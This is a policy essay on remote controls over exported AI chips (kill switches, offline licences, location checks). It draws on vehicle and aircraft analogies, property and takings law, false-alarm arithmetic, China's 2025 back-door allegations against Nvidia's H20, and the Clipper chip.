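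Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign government can stop the chips now on sale, despite China's allegations about Nvidia's. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) says he knows of no widely documented case in which Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledged remotely disabling customers' chips over an export-control violation. He adds that a manufacturer would have to build in the function deliberately. His warning that the next batch of chips may contain a kill switch is speculation. The argument is therefore about what governments should allow to be built, and the lack of past cases does little to answer it.

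The claim that an unspoken threat limits policy is the hardest to test, because a government that kept quiet out of fear would be unlikely to say so. The threat must also be believable. Reiners thinks European fears are overblown, since Washington has less self-destructive ways to press its allies than ordering its most profitable companies to cut off their customers. This is a good reason to doubt that the United States would switch off chips across Europe, but it applies less to a single data centre owned by an uncooperative company, because switching that off would cost Nvidia very little revenue.

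Even if all three premises hold, whether the control is unacceptable depends on the alternative. If the alternative to a chip with a switch is no chip, a government might reasonably accept the switch and keep its most important services on other hardware. The premises show only that the control is a drawback even when nobody uses it, and that the drawback grows with the importance of the services running on the chip.

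### Tractors, buses and fighter aircraft

Other remotely connected goods give some idea of how realistic the fear is. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere farm machinery dealership. According to Fylyppov and Lister's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, the troops took 27 machines, and GPS units showed that some had travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found them remotely locked.

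The story rests on one unnamed contact of CNN's in Melitopol. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, credits the Ukrainian dealership with the lock, while The Drive notes that the reports do not identify who was responsible. If the account is right, it shows that someone can track an expensive machine into hostile territory and make it useless there. It does not show a government coercing another government, or anyone disabling a machine that a customer had bought and paid for. The closest parallel is a smuggled chip, and supporters of chip controls could fairly claim the case for their side. (The contact also said that the thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that they could still earn something by selling the harvesters for parts.)

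The Norwegian case involves honest buyers. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, to update software and diagnose faults. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection, so the test did not support the fear that the buses were sending out pictures.

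Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus or built anything for that purpose. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that Yutong had not concealed its systems particularly well, which a manufacturer hiding a back door would be expected to do. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible", that it updates buses only with the operator's approval, and that the updates do not affect vehicle control. Asking for approval is compatible with what Ruter found, but the claim of impossibility contradicts it. Ruter's finding is stronger evidence because it came from testing a bus, though Ruter itself described the risk as theoretical.

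The bus test is the most useful of these cases for thinking about chips, because the potential switch was an ordinary maintenance connection. The Dutch bus was safe from remote interference only because it could not receive remote updates. Ruter also found a way to protect the Yutong bus while keeping its updates. The bus had a single connection between its critical functions and the outside world, so Ruter could cut that connection when needed or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect them. An operator could protect a data centre against a shutdown command in much the same way, but this would not protect chips that depend on expiring licences, because the licences would still run out.

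With the F-35, the American fighter aircraft that many allies fly, there was no demonstrated switch at all. Old rumours of one returned in early 2025 after Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that it was possible. Switzerland's defence department said that it was not, OPB (2025) reported, and on 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme stated: "There is no kill switch." Official denials are weak evidence when they come from the government under suspicion, but the Belgian and Swiss ones came from buyers, who had some reason to look. (They also had a reason to defend their own purchases.)

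Fear of a switch affected what some governments considered buying, even without a switch. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy, amid wider tensions with Washington. Germany kept its order, according to Defensemirror's *Germany to Keep F-35 Aircraft Order Despite America’s ‘Unpredictable’ Policies* (2025). This is modest support for the claim that a possible switch influences governments, but these reports do not show that it changed their foreign policy.

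### The reply that buyers depend on the supplier anyway

The main reply to the objection also draws on the F-35. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who report that the aircraft has no kill switch as such but needs constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data. A former American defence official told them that all of this flows through the United States, which can turn it off. According to the reply, if Washington can ground an ally's aircraft by withholding parts and data, a switch would add little. The same would be true of chips, since buyers need Nvidia's updates and repairs and will want its next generation of processors.

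The reply is right that removing the switch would not make a buyer independent, but an AI chip depends on its supplier much less than a fighter does. In its owner's data centre, it can keep running the software it already has, with no foreign intelligence and few spare parts. Suppose a country owns 10,000 chips, 5 per cent of them fail each year, and the United States stops all supplies. After one year 9,500 would still work, and after three years about 8,600. If the chips also needed licences that each permit 30 days of work at full speed, and an expired licence cut performance to 1 per cent, as in RAND's version of offline licensing, the 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 a month after the last renewal.

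A warehouse of spares would largely solve the first problem. It would not help with the second, because the spares would need licences too.

The table compares the measures for chips that an owner runs in its own building.

| What the supplier's government does | How soon capacity falls | How narrowly it can aim | How the measure ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses new chips | Slowly, as old chips fail and fall behind newer ones | At a company or country | Deliveries resume, possibly after months |
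| Withholds updates and repairs | Slowly, unless a serious fault or security flaw appears | At a customer, if nobody passes the updates on | Service resumes and the owner catches up |
| Lets licences lapse | When the permitted work runs out | At a single chip | A new licence restores full speed |
| Sends a shutdown command | At once, if the chip is connected | At a single chip | A second command, if the design allows a restart |

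The most important difference between cutting off supplies and switching off chips is speed. When supplies stop, a government has months or years to negotiate, ration what it has, or find another supplier. A switch can take that time away, and with it most of the country's resilience. The gap is sometimes smaller, because a serious security flaw could make withheld updates urgent within days. It also depends on the switch's design. A two-year licence would leave the importing government about as much time as an embargo on new chips does, but for the same reason it would be of little use against a smuggler.

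Selectivity could weaken or strengthen the objection. A government that can disable individual chips can limit the harm by stopping only the company it suspects and sparing a hospital. But this precision also makes a threat easier to carry out and so more credible. Export licences are selective too, since BIS can already refuse one buyer and approve its neighbour, but a refusal blocks only future deliveries and leaves the buyer's existing chips running.

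If a false alarm shut down their chips, owners would much rather have a shutdown that can be reversed in minutes than one that destroys the hardware. But a reversible shutdown is also more effective for coercion, because the target has a reason to give in if that would get the chips turned back on. Destroying the chips would end that leverage. Officials may also be more willing to order a shutdown that they expect to lift the following week.

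### What happened when Washington cut off two AI models

In June 2026 a US government directive quickly cut off access to AI models, rather than chips, for Americans as well as the foreigners it targeted. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American AI company received the directive at 5:21 in the afternoon on 12 June. It had to deny its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing the models for all customers, because it could not separate American users from others, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

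The government issued the order because it believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, not to extract anything from its allies. Reiners calls it a knee-jerk response with the only tool available. Although the episode is weak evidence of coercion, it strongly suggests that Washington will use export controls to stop a service that people abroad already use, including in allied countries, and that it may do so without warning. A sudden cutoff could disrupt a hospital that relies on such a service whatever the motive, so even a country that discounts coercion altogether has a reason to worry about resilience.

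The episode also shows that the reply about existing dependence works best for customers who rent their computing. According to Mondaq, disconnecting a customer from a data centre is simpler than disabling a device on the customer's premises, which requires remote access to it. A ministry that rents its computing from an American cloud company can already lose it in an afternoon, so a switch in the chips would hardly change its position. A switch would matter more for Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which Chavez lists as having 1,528 H100s in Copenhagen, paid for by the Danish government and a Danish foundation. Owning the machines gives Denmark some protection against a sudden cut-off, and an American licensing requirement built into them would remove much of that protection.

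### Whether location reports raise the same fear

Software that only reports a chip's location cannot shut the chip down. A current example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which helps customers prove where their chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool so that they could verify their chips' identity and location in BIS audits. Nvidia did not mention a shutdown function in the announcement. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program that has read-only access to the chips and sends their data to a cloud service run by Nvidia.

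If a location report showed something BIS disliked, BIS could respond only with inquiries and the slow measures in the table. Location reporting would make those measures easier to target, so it adds a little to American leverage. It does not let anyone stop a service overnight, so dependence alone is a weak objection to it.

Buyers may reasonably ask what controls would come next, because some advocates want to combine tracking with remote disablement. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for a version of region locking, and describes that combination as an enormous transfer of power to the United States. The whole argument about dependence would apply to a chip with both functions.

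Someone might add such a function later through a software update, the same route Ruter found in the bus. Only the manufacturer can sign an H100's firmware, so an owner who wants updates has to trust that they will not add a new restriction. Delaying and inspecting updates would help if the owner could tell what they did. Even chips that send no data to anyone are exposed in this way. A government worried about remote disablement therefore has more reason to ask who can sign new firmware for its chips than who knows where they are.

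## What the buyer of a chip owns

The owner of an H100 can sell it, rent it out or break it up for parts, but cannot install firmware that Nvidia has not signed. A chip that also reported to an outsider, or needed an outsider's permission to run, would give the owner even less control. The company that bought the chip could object to this whether or not its government did. If Malaysia agreed by treaty to American location checks, for example, a data-centre company in Johor might still complain that it had not been asked.

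### Ownership as a set of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold. The best-known list comes from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by Tony Honoré, an Oxford lawyer internationally known for his work on the subject (Hodgson 2012, *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)*). The list includes the rights to possess a thing and keep others away from it, to use it, to decide who else may use it, to take the income from it, and to sell or destroy it. It also includes security against having the thing taken away, and a ban on using it harmfully. On Honoré's account, some limits are therefore part of ownership, and an owner bound by them is still a full owner.

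The three kinds of control affect these rights very differently.

| Right | Location check | Offline licence | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|
| To possess the chip and exclude others | The owner keeps the chip, but an outsider learns roughly where it is | The owner keeps the chip | The owner keeps the chip |
| To use it | No direct effect | Lasts only while someone renews the licence | Ends while the chip is off |
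| To decide who else uses it | No direct effect | The issuer can make renewal depend on who the users are | The holder of the key can override the owner's choice |
| To earn income from it | No direct effect | As secure as the next renewal | Stops, perhaps in breach of the owner's contracts with customers |
| To sell it | A forbidden sale becomes easier to detect | The price depends on whether the issuer will renew for the next owner | A disabled chip is worth little unless someone can restore it |

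The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld had earlier distinguished several things that people loosely call rights. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’*, an article that combines his work with Honoré's, concludes that the bundle contains rights, privileges, powers and immunities. An owner has a privilege to run a chip if no law forbids it, and a power to sell it if the sale will transfer the title. An export rule can remove the privilege without affecting how the chip works, whereas a lapsed operating licence can stop the chip from running while the owner is still legally permitted to run it.

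Some legal philosophers reject the idea that property is a bundle of rights and see it as a single right to exclusive use. The mechanisms rank in much the same order on this view, because a location check leaves exclusive use almost intact, while an operating licence lets whoever controls it decide whether the owner can use the chip.

### From buying a chip to controlling it

The buyer argues that the company owns the chip because it bought it, and that only an owner may control what it owns, so nobody else may control the chip.

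The argument is weak where it moves from owning a chip to having sole control over it. In the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), Chief Justice Roberts quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who defined property as the "sole and despotic dominion" that one man claims over things. But Roberts then restated the idea "in less exuberant terms", as a right to exclude others that is fundamental to property. The same judgment lists restrictions that American courts treat as regulation of property, including zoning rules, orders to stop mining gold and a ban on selling eagle feathers that did not end anyone's ownership of them.

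The ownership objection also depends on what the company bought. If the seller disclosed an operating licence and the buyer signed, the buyer bought a chip whose licence must be renewed. It is then harder to call the mechanism an intrusion on the purchase, because the buyer accepted it as one of the terms.

Anyone who wants to control a chip after selling it needs a justification, which can be either the owner's agreement or a legal power. Being technically able to control the chip is not enough. Location checks need less justification than shutdowns because they do not interfere with the owner's decisions.

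### Sale, licence and patent exhaustion

Sellers have tried to keep control of their products through patents. In the United States, the case that most limits this is the Supreme Court's *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017). Lexmark sold printer toner cartridges at full price, or at roughly 20 per cent off to customers who signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip on the discounted cartridges prevented reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, found ways round the microchip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. Lexmark could not sue these companies for breach of contract, because they had signed nothing, so it sued them for patent infringement.

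Lexmark lost because a patent holder's patent rights in an item end when it sells that item, whatever restrictions it announces. Lawyers call this rule exhaustion. According to Justia's summary of *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017), the patent holder gets one reward for each item, at whatever price it considers satisfactory. The seller may still enforce a restriction under contract law against the person who agreed to it.

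Unlike a sale, a patent licence, which is permission to make or sell an invention, gives up only some of the patent holder's rights. The holder can sue a manufacturer that goes beyond the licence's terms. SCOTUSblog quotes the court's explanation that an item in commerce "should not be shaded by a legal cloud on title". A company that wants lasting control over its chips therefore has a reason to lease them or rent out computing time instead of selling them.

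Suppose Nvidia sells an H100 in Johor on terms that forbid resale, and the buyer sells it to a company in Jakarta. Nvidia could sue the first buyer for breach of contract. It could not use its American patents against the Indonesian company, even if that company later shipped the chip to California, because the court held that a sale abroad exhausts American patent rights too. (Justice Ginsburg dissented on this point, arguing that a sale made outside the American patent system should not use up rights within it.)

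The US government can still punish the resale. The court was deciding how far a patent holder's rights extend, and BIS does not rely on Nvidia's patents. A buyer can draw some support from the older common-law principle against restrictions on resale, which underlies the judgment and which the court traced to the seventeenth-century judge Edward Coke. But a legislature can override the common law, as it has done with export controls.

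The judgment also did not forbid the microchip, which the court described as part of the background; it ruled only on the patent claims. This is a problem for chip buyers because a technical lock, unlike Lexmark's contract, restricts whoever holds the product, including people who never agreed to the restriction. O'Gara and colleagues note that hardware mechanisms could help companies enforce their own terms of service. Their example is customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of its terms, partly because this may cost less than buying data-centre chips. A buyer who fully accepts export controls could still worry that the seller would use the same mechanism to protect its prices.

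### Controls disclosed at sale, added later, or attached to supply

If the seller discloses a mechanism before the sale, the buyer can refuse or ask for a lower price. Lexmark's pricing is a good example of how this should work, because customers could accept restrictions on a cartridge in return for a discount or pay more for one without them. Buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer choices. If a law required the mechanism in every exported chip, no unrestricted version would be on sale at any price, and a buyer's agreement would mean little more than that they knew about the mechanism.

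With an update, the seller changes the product after the buyer has paid for it. A company that paid $40,000 for an unrestricted chip, then received an update that added an operating licence, would own a less valuable chip without having received a discount. It might have clicked to accept the update, but if refusing meant going without security fixes, the click is poor evidence of agreement. The buyer's complaint is strongest in this case, at least where the sale contract did not clearly allow such a change.

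American search law similarly distinguishes between what came with an object and what someone added later, though disclosure matters less than one might expect. The excerpts in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Jones v. United States* (2012) compare two cases. In Karo (1984), government agents put a radio beeper in a container before a buyer took delivery, with the original owner's consent but without the buyer's knowledge. The Supreme Court held that the installation and handover were not a search of the buyer, and later explained that he had accepted the container "as it came to him, beeper and all". In Jones, agents attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep that a suspect already had and recorded its movements for 28 days. The Court held that this was a search.

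An update that makes an existing chip report its location falls between these two. Justice Alito raised a similar case in Jones, asking whether police would commit a trespass by sending a radio signal to switch on a stolen-vehicle detector that came with the car. The majority replied that signals without a physical intrusion fall under a different test, which asks what privacy people reasonably expect. A chip owner has a fairly weak case under that test. Justice Sotomayor worried that GPS records reveal a person's family, politics and religion, but a processor bolted into a rack stays in one place. A location check is also far less precise than the tracker on the Jeep, which was accurate to within 50 to 100 feet. These rules also restrain the government, not Nvidia, which has its own policy of accepting only functions that the user knows about and controls.

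A seller can also leave chips it has already sold unchanged and make the control a condition of future supplies or support, as Nvidia has done by requiring neoclouds abroad to use its location tool. The owner can refuse and keep its existing chips, but its freedom to do so depends on how soon it needs more. A neocloud that must expand every year to keep its customers may have no practical choice, while a university with one cluster could refuse and keep using it for years.

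Customers who rent chips from a cloud company can't object to a control on grounds of ownership, because the company owns the chips. If a control stops a rented chip, the customer has whatever claim its contract provides, typically against the cloud company. The customer may still have a good complaint about interruption or privacy. If sellers responded to the ownership objection by leasing chips instead of selling them, they would remove its legal basis and leave users with less control than before.

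### Conditions on exported goods

Defenders of controls can reply that buyers of export-controlled goods have never had full ownership rights. A company in Johor that bought an H100 under American rules already needed permission to pass it on to a Chinese company. A location check leaves the company's limited right to resell unchanged. It only makes unlawful resale easier to detect, and no buyer has a right to avoid that detection.

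This seems to me only a partial defence of location checks, because the company could reply that false alarms also burden honest owners. It is a much weaker defence of automatic shutdowns. An owner under a legal duty can refuse to comply, explain, or argue in court that the duty does not apply, whereas a technical block takes effect before anyone has heard the argument.

The Supreme Court case *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) shows how that difference can matter. A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop without charge so that the government could keep the market stable. In 2002–2003 the share was 47 per cent. The Horne family refused and turned away the trucks the government sent. Officials then fined them the value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Hornes could challenge the demand as a defence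 against the fine, without having to pay first and sue afterwards, and after more than ten years they won.

If officials could have locked the raisins remotely, the Hornes could not have sold them during the case. They might still have won, but a business that cannot sell its stock may not survive a decade of litigation. Chips lose their value in less time than that, so an owner who won after ten years would recover obsolete hardware.

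The same delay would help a smuggler, who could keep his chips running throughout the case and get all the use he wanted from them before it ended. The law does sometimes act first for this reason, as when customs officers detain a suspicious shipment at a port. But in a customs detention, an identifiable official has made a decision about particular goods, and the owner knows whom to challenge. The rejoinder is therefore strongest against automatic shutdowns and much weaker against an order that an official signs after looking at the evidence.

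### What American owners could claim

An American company whose chips the government disabled could sue under the takings clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The company would usually sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Because the clause does not forbid the taking, winning would bring the company money but would not by itself get the chips switched back on.

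In Horne v. Department of Agriculture, the Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects movable property as fully as land, so it covers chips. Whether disabling a chip is a "taking" is harder to settle, because American law distinguishes sharply between appropriating property and restricting its use. The government must pay for property it appropriates, however small the loss. When it restricts use, courts weigh the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action, and owners often get nothing.

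A disabled chip looks more like restricted property, because the owner still has it and the government has neither acquired it nor used it. The orders to stop mining gold are a close parallel, since they also left owners with property they could not use, and the court in Cedar Point put those orders under the more flexible test. In Horne it also repeated an earlier remark that owners of movable property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. An owner who bought a chip knowing about the switch would find it especially hard to show that the shutdown upset reasonable expectations. If the government instead required the company to run official work on 47 per cent of its chips without payment, the case would begin to resemble the taking of raisins in Horne.

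Chip owners could base a more ambitious argument on Cedar Point. California let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The court held that the state had taken part of the growers' right to exclude, even though the visits were short and intermittent. It relied partly on Loretto, an earlier case in which a law made a landlord accept a half-inch cable and two small boxes on her roof. The court found a taking there although she lost almost nothing. A chip owner might argue that a compulsory location check is like the organisers' right of entry, and that a compulsory licensing circuit is like the boxes on the landlord's roof.

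Neither comparison is very convincing. The boxes in Loretto belonged to a cable company, but the circuit belongs to the chip's owner. The invasions that the court listed in Cedar Point, "by plane, boat, cable, or beachcomber", were physical, and a random number arriving over the internet is not much like them. A court could extend the idea to electronic access, but it would be making new law.

The judgment also has limits that would help the government. According to OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid*, isolated trespasses are not takings, and neither are rules that match long-standing restrictions on property. The government may also demand access in return for a benefit, if the demand is closely connected to the purpose of the rule and roughly proportionate to it. BIS could describe an export licence as the benefit and a location check as the condition. A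 location check is obviously connected to preventing smuggling, and the burden is small. BIS would find it harder to show proportionality for a mechanism that could stop a chip altogether.

Horne shows where this reasoning might not apply. The government compared raisins to pesticides because the Court had once allowed it to require pesticide makers to disclose trade secrets in return for permission to sell. Chief Justice Roberts rejected the comparison: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He held that selling produce was an ordinary use of property, and that the government could not treat permission to do it as a special favour. Officials would argue that exporting advanced chips is more like selling pesticides, and they would probably succeed. That argument is weaker for a company in the United States that only wants to run its own computers on its own premises.

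### Owners outside the United States

The Hornes and the Cedar Point growers were in California, and so was their property. Neither judgment decided whether a Malaysian company can bring a claim under the US Constitution for chips in Malaysia. The company would have to win that argument before it could argue that a shutdown is a taking, and even an American owner could easily lose the second argument. An American cloud company with chips in the same building would probably have a stronger claim.

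The Malaysian company could sue the United States in a Malaysian court, but states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts for governmental acts, and an order made under export law would be hard to present as anything else. Suing Nvidia instead would avoid the immunity problem. The result would then depend on the sale contract, which might allow the shutdown, send disputes to an American court, or excuse Nvidia for obeying the law. A Malaysian judge could refuse to enforce some of these terms, though a judgment against Nvidia would be easiest to collect if the company had assets in Malaysia.

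Investment treaties would probably not help the company in Johor. They let foreign investors bring claims directly against a government, often before an international tribunal, and many require compensation for expropriation. But they typically protect companies from one treaty country that have invested in the other. The company in Johor has invested in Malaysia, and buying an American product is not ordinarily an investment in the United States. If an American company owned the data centre, it would be a foreign investor, but its treaty claim would be against Malaysia, which did not switch anything off.

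A Malaysian company that owned a data centre in Texas would fit the usual pattern better. It would still need a treaty between the two countries that allowed such claims, and would have to overcome any clause reserving the right to act for national security. For most foreign buyers, the practical course is to ask their own government to take up the case. The remedy then depends on diplomacy, and a company with 1,000 chips may not be a priority.

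### One false alarm a day

The lack of a remedy would matter less if controls never made mistakes. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 honestly held chips every day, and 0.01 per cent of the checks wrongly flag a chip as out of place:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1\ \text{wrongly flagged chip a day}$$

The error rate is invented for the example. Even 99.99 per cent accuracy, which would be very good, produces 365 false alarms a year. If smugglers took ten other chips from the same operator during the year and the system caught them all, an official who treated each alarm as proof of smuggling would be wrong in about 97 per cent of cases.

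If errors were independent, a second check would greatly reduce false alarms. Both checks would fail together once in 100 million times, or about once every 27 years for this fleet. But the chips in a data centre share cables and routers, so they can fail together. A fault that made every chip in the building fail its checks on one day in 10,000 would give the same average error rate for a single check, but all 10,000 false alarms would come on the same day. Repeating the check would not help until someone repaired the fault.

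Operators could tolerate scattered false alarms. At a 5 per cent annual failure rate, ordinary breakdowns would outnumber the false alarms, and operators of large clusters plan for breakdowns. But they cannot cover a shutdown of the whole site with a few spares.

The notice an owner should receive depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only prompts a question, an email and a second check are probably enough. If it could lead to a shutdown, the owner should first be told which chip failed, when and on what evidence, and have time to answer. A smuggler would gain very little from a 30-day notice period, which is 1.6 per cent of a chip's five-year working life. The delay is a bigger problem if the mechanism enforces a limit on AI training, because a forbidden training run might finish within the 30 days.

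An appeal should go to someone other than the body that ran the check, and the chip should normally keep running during the appeal. Offline licences make this difficult because they can expire first. If a licence lasts 30 days and an appeal takes 60, the owner loses the use of the chip for a month before getting an answer, unless the issuer grants an extension. Sending an inspector to look at the chip would often be the quickest way to settle the appeal, but in Johor that requires Malaysia's consent.

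Compensation for single chips would be cheap. A $40,000 chip that lasts five years costs about $22 a day, so ten days of wrongful shutdown comes to roughly $220. If each of 365 false alarms in a year shut down one chip for ten days, the total would be about $80,000, on hardware worth $400 million. A ten-day shutdown of the entire site would cost $2.2 million at the same rate. That figure leaves out customers who go elsewhere and work that the operator has to repeat, which may be the larger losses. The usual American measure of compensation, the market value of the property taken, would probably leave them out too. An owner in Texas could at least ask a court to decide, but the owner in Johor would have little to rely on unless the sale contract or an agreement between the two governments had already promised payment.

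## The dispute over back doors in Nvidia's chips for China

Most objections to chip controls concern mechanisms that governments might require in the future. In July 2025, however, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), raised the suspicion that an American chip already on sale in China, Nvidia's H20, contained such mechanisms. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within American export limits. The CAC demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor" risks, citing American talk of tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

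Tracking, remote shutdown and back doors are separate issues. A back door is a way into a chip that is hidden from its owner, and someone could use it to track the chip, shut it down or copy data. A location check that Nvidia describes in the manual can track a chip, but it is not a back door. Evidence that someone could track the H20 would therefore not show that it had a back door or could be shut down remotely.

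### From a bill in Washington to a summons in Beijing

The American discussion began in May 2025, when Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track chips it had sold, but TechSpot reported that independent experts agreed with Foster. According to The Express Tribune, his proposed bill would have gone beyond tracking and also prevented anyone from activating unlicensed chips. On 8 May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. His office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) presented the act as a way to keep advanced chips from countries such as China.

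In July the Trump administration lifted its block on H20 sales. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that manufacturers might have built hidden back doors into foreign chips and could use them to control devices remotely. That same week the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July.

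English versions of the CAC's notice differ on its most important sentence. In Geopolitechs' translation, American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature", which doesn't mean that any chip on sale contains them. Other versions turn this into a claim that Nvidia had built them into its chips. In TRT World (2025), the experts say that Nvidia's chips have these technologies. The version that the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) says that the chips have location tracking and can shut down remotely. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports that the regulator asserted the H20 had a back-door vulnerability because both technologies were built into it.

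The notice did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20. Its account resembles Foster's remarks, though the CAC may have had other people in mind. The later demonstration on H100s suggests that "mature" was roughly right for location checks, if it meant that Nvidia could add one to existing chips with new software. The word was much less accurate for remote shutdown, which Ansari still rated as needing research in April 2026.

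Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported. Nobody has publicly proved that they do. Even a Chinese government adviser, Pan Helin, described what would follow "if" the chips had such risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025).

A working tracker would be fairly easy to detect. AI chips have no network connection of their own, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out, so a tracker would have to send its reports through the owner's servers and cables, where Chinese engineers could look for them. A dormant kill switch sends nothing until someone uses it, and a buyer cannot completely rule one out by testing. Nvidia therefore could not prove its denial, and the CAC could sustain the suspicion without producing evidence.

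The summons itself carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company under the laws the CAC cited at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a much greater threat, because it could reduce Nvidia's sales in China, which had been $17 billion in its previous financial year, or 13 per cent of its total. The CAC had opened such a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of buying them.

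### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

In August 2025 Nvidia published a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, rejecting both the American proposals and the Chinese allegation. Its main argument is that a kill switch would create a single point of failure, whereas engineers protect systems with several layers of safeguards so that no one flaw can bring them down. If the switch were built into the silicon, owners could not remove it, and anyone who obtained the means to operate it could disable every chip. Hospitals use Nvidia's chips in CT scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so someone who gained control of the switch could do serious harm.

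This is a strong argument against a shutdown command, but other mechanisms would fail in different ways. With offline licensing, a thief who stole the issuer's key could issue licences, which would defeat the control without hurting any owner. Owners would be at risk if an attacker kept the issuer offline until their licences ran out. A location check would give a thief even less to steal, because the landmark server needs only the chips' public keys. An attacker who took over the server could learn roughly where chips were or falsely report them missing, but could not stop the chips from working unless someone had made their operation depend on the result of the check.

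Nvidia's chips already depend on a central secret, the company's firmware-signing key. A thief who had it could make malicious firmware look genuine. Nvidia accepts this risk because signed firmware keeps out many other attackers. Critics who object that a control creates a single point of failure therefore also need to show that it adds more risk than its purpose justifies.

Some supporters of kill switches had compared them to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Nvidia replied that those features are optional software under the user's control. This reply combines two distinctions, between software and hardware and between optional and compulsory, and owners have more reason to care about the second. If a chip must run a program to get its next licence, the owner has no more control over that program than over a circuit, whereas a key in the silicon that signs only when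 the owner asks is harmless. Hardware does have a real disadvantage, which is that nobody can patch it after the sale. Nvidia weakened its distinction in November 2026, when it required neoclouds abroad to use its location software.

The post barely mentions location checks. It argues against controls that can disable chips "without user knowledge and consent", and a disclosed check that only reports a chip's location does not disable the chip.

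### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government introduced the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, but the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications for the United States, had designed it so that investigators could still listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. With every call, the chip also sent that call's key, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could read it. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the call, an arrangement known as key escrow.

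In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the receiving chip tested the block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so it would accept a random fake about once in 65,536 (2^16) attempts. A user could have a computer try fakes until one passed, then make an encrypted call that investigators could not decrypt. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government eventually gave up on the scheme.

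Nvidia says in its post that Clipper's flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. But the flaw Blaze found let users escape surveillance and did not let criminals listen in. For chips, it is stronger evidence that smugglers will fool a control than that hackers will take one over. The fear of a takeover came instead from the store of keys, because anyone who stole both halves of a key could have decrypted its owner's calls.

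A location check differs from Clipper in what it gives an outsider. Clipper gave access to private conversations and relied on a government store of secret keys, while a location check gives the outsider only a chip's identity and rough position, with no secret key. Disclosure alone does not distinguish the two, because the government had announced Clipper openly. The comparison with Clipper fits offline licensing better, because there an outsider does hold a secret that the owner's use of the machine depends on.

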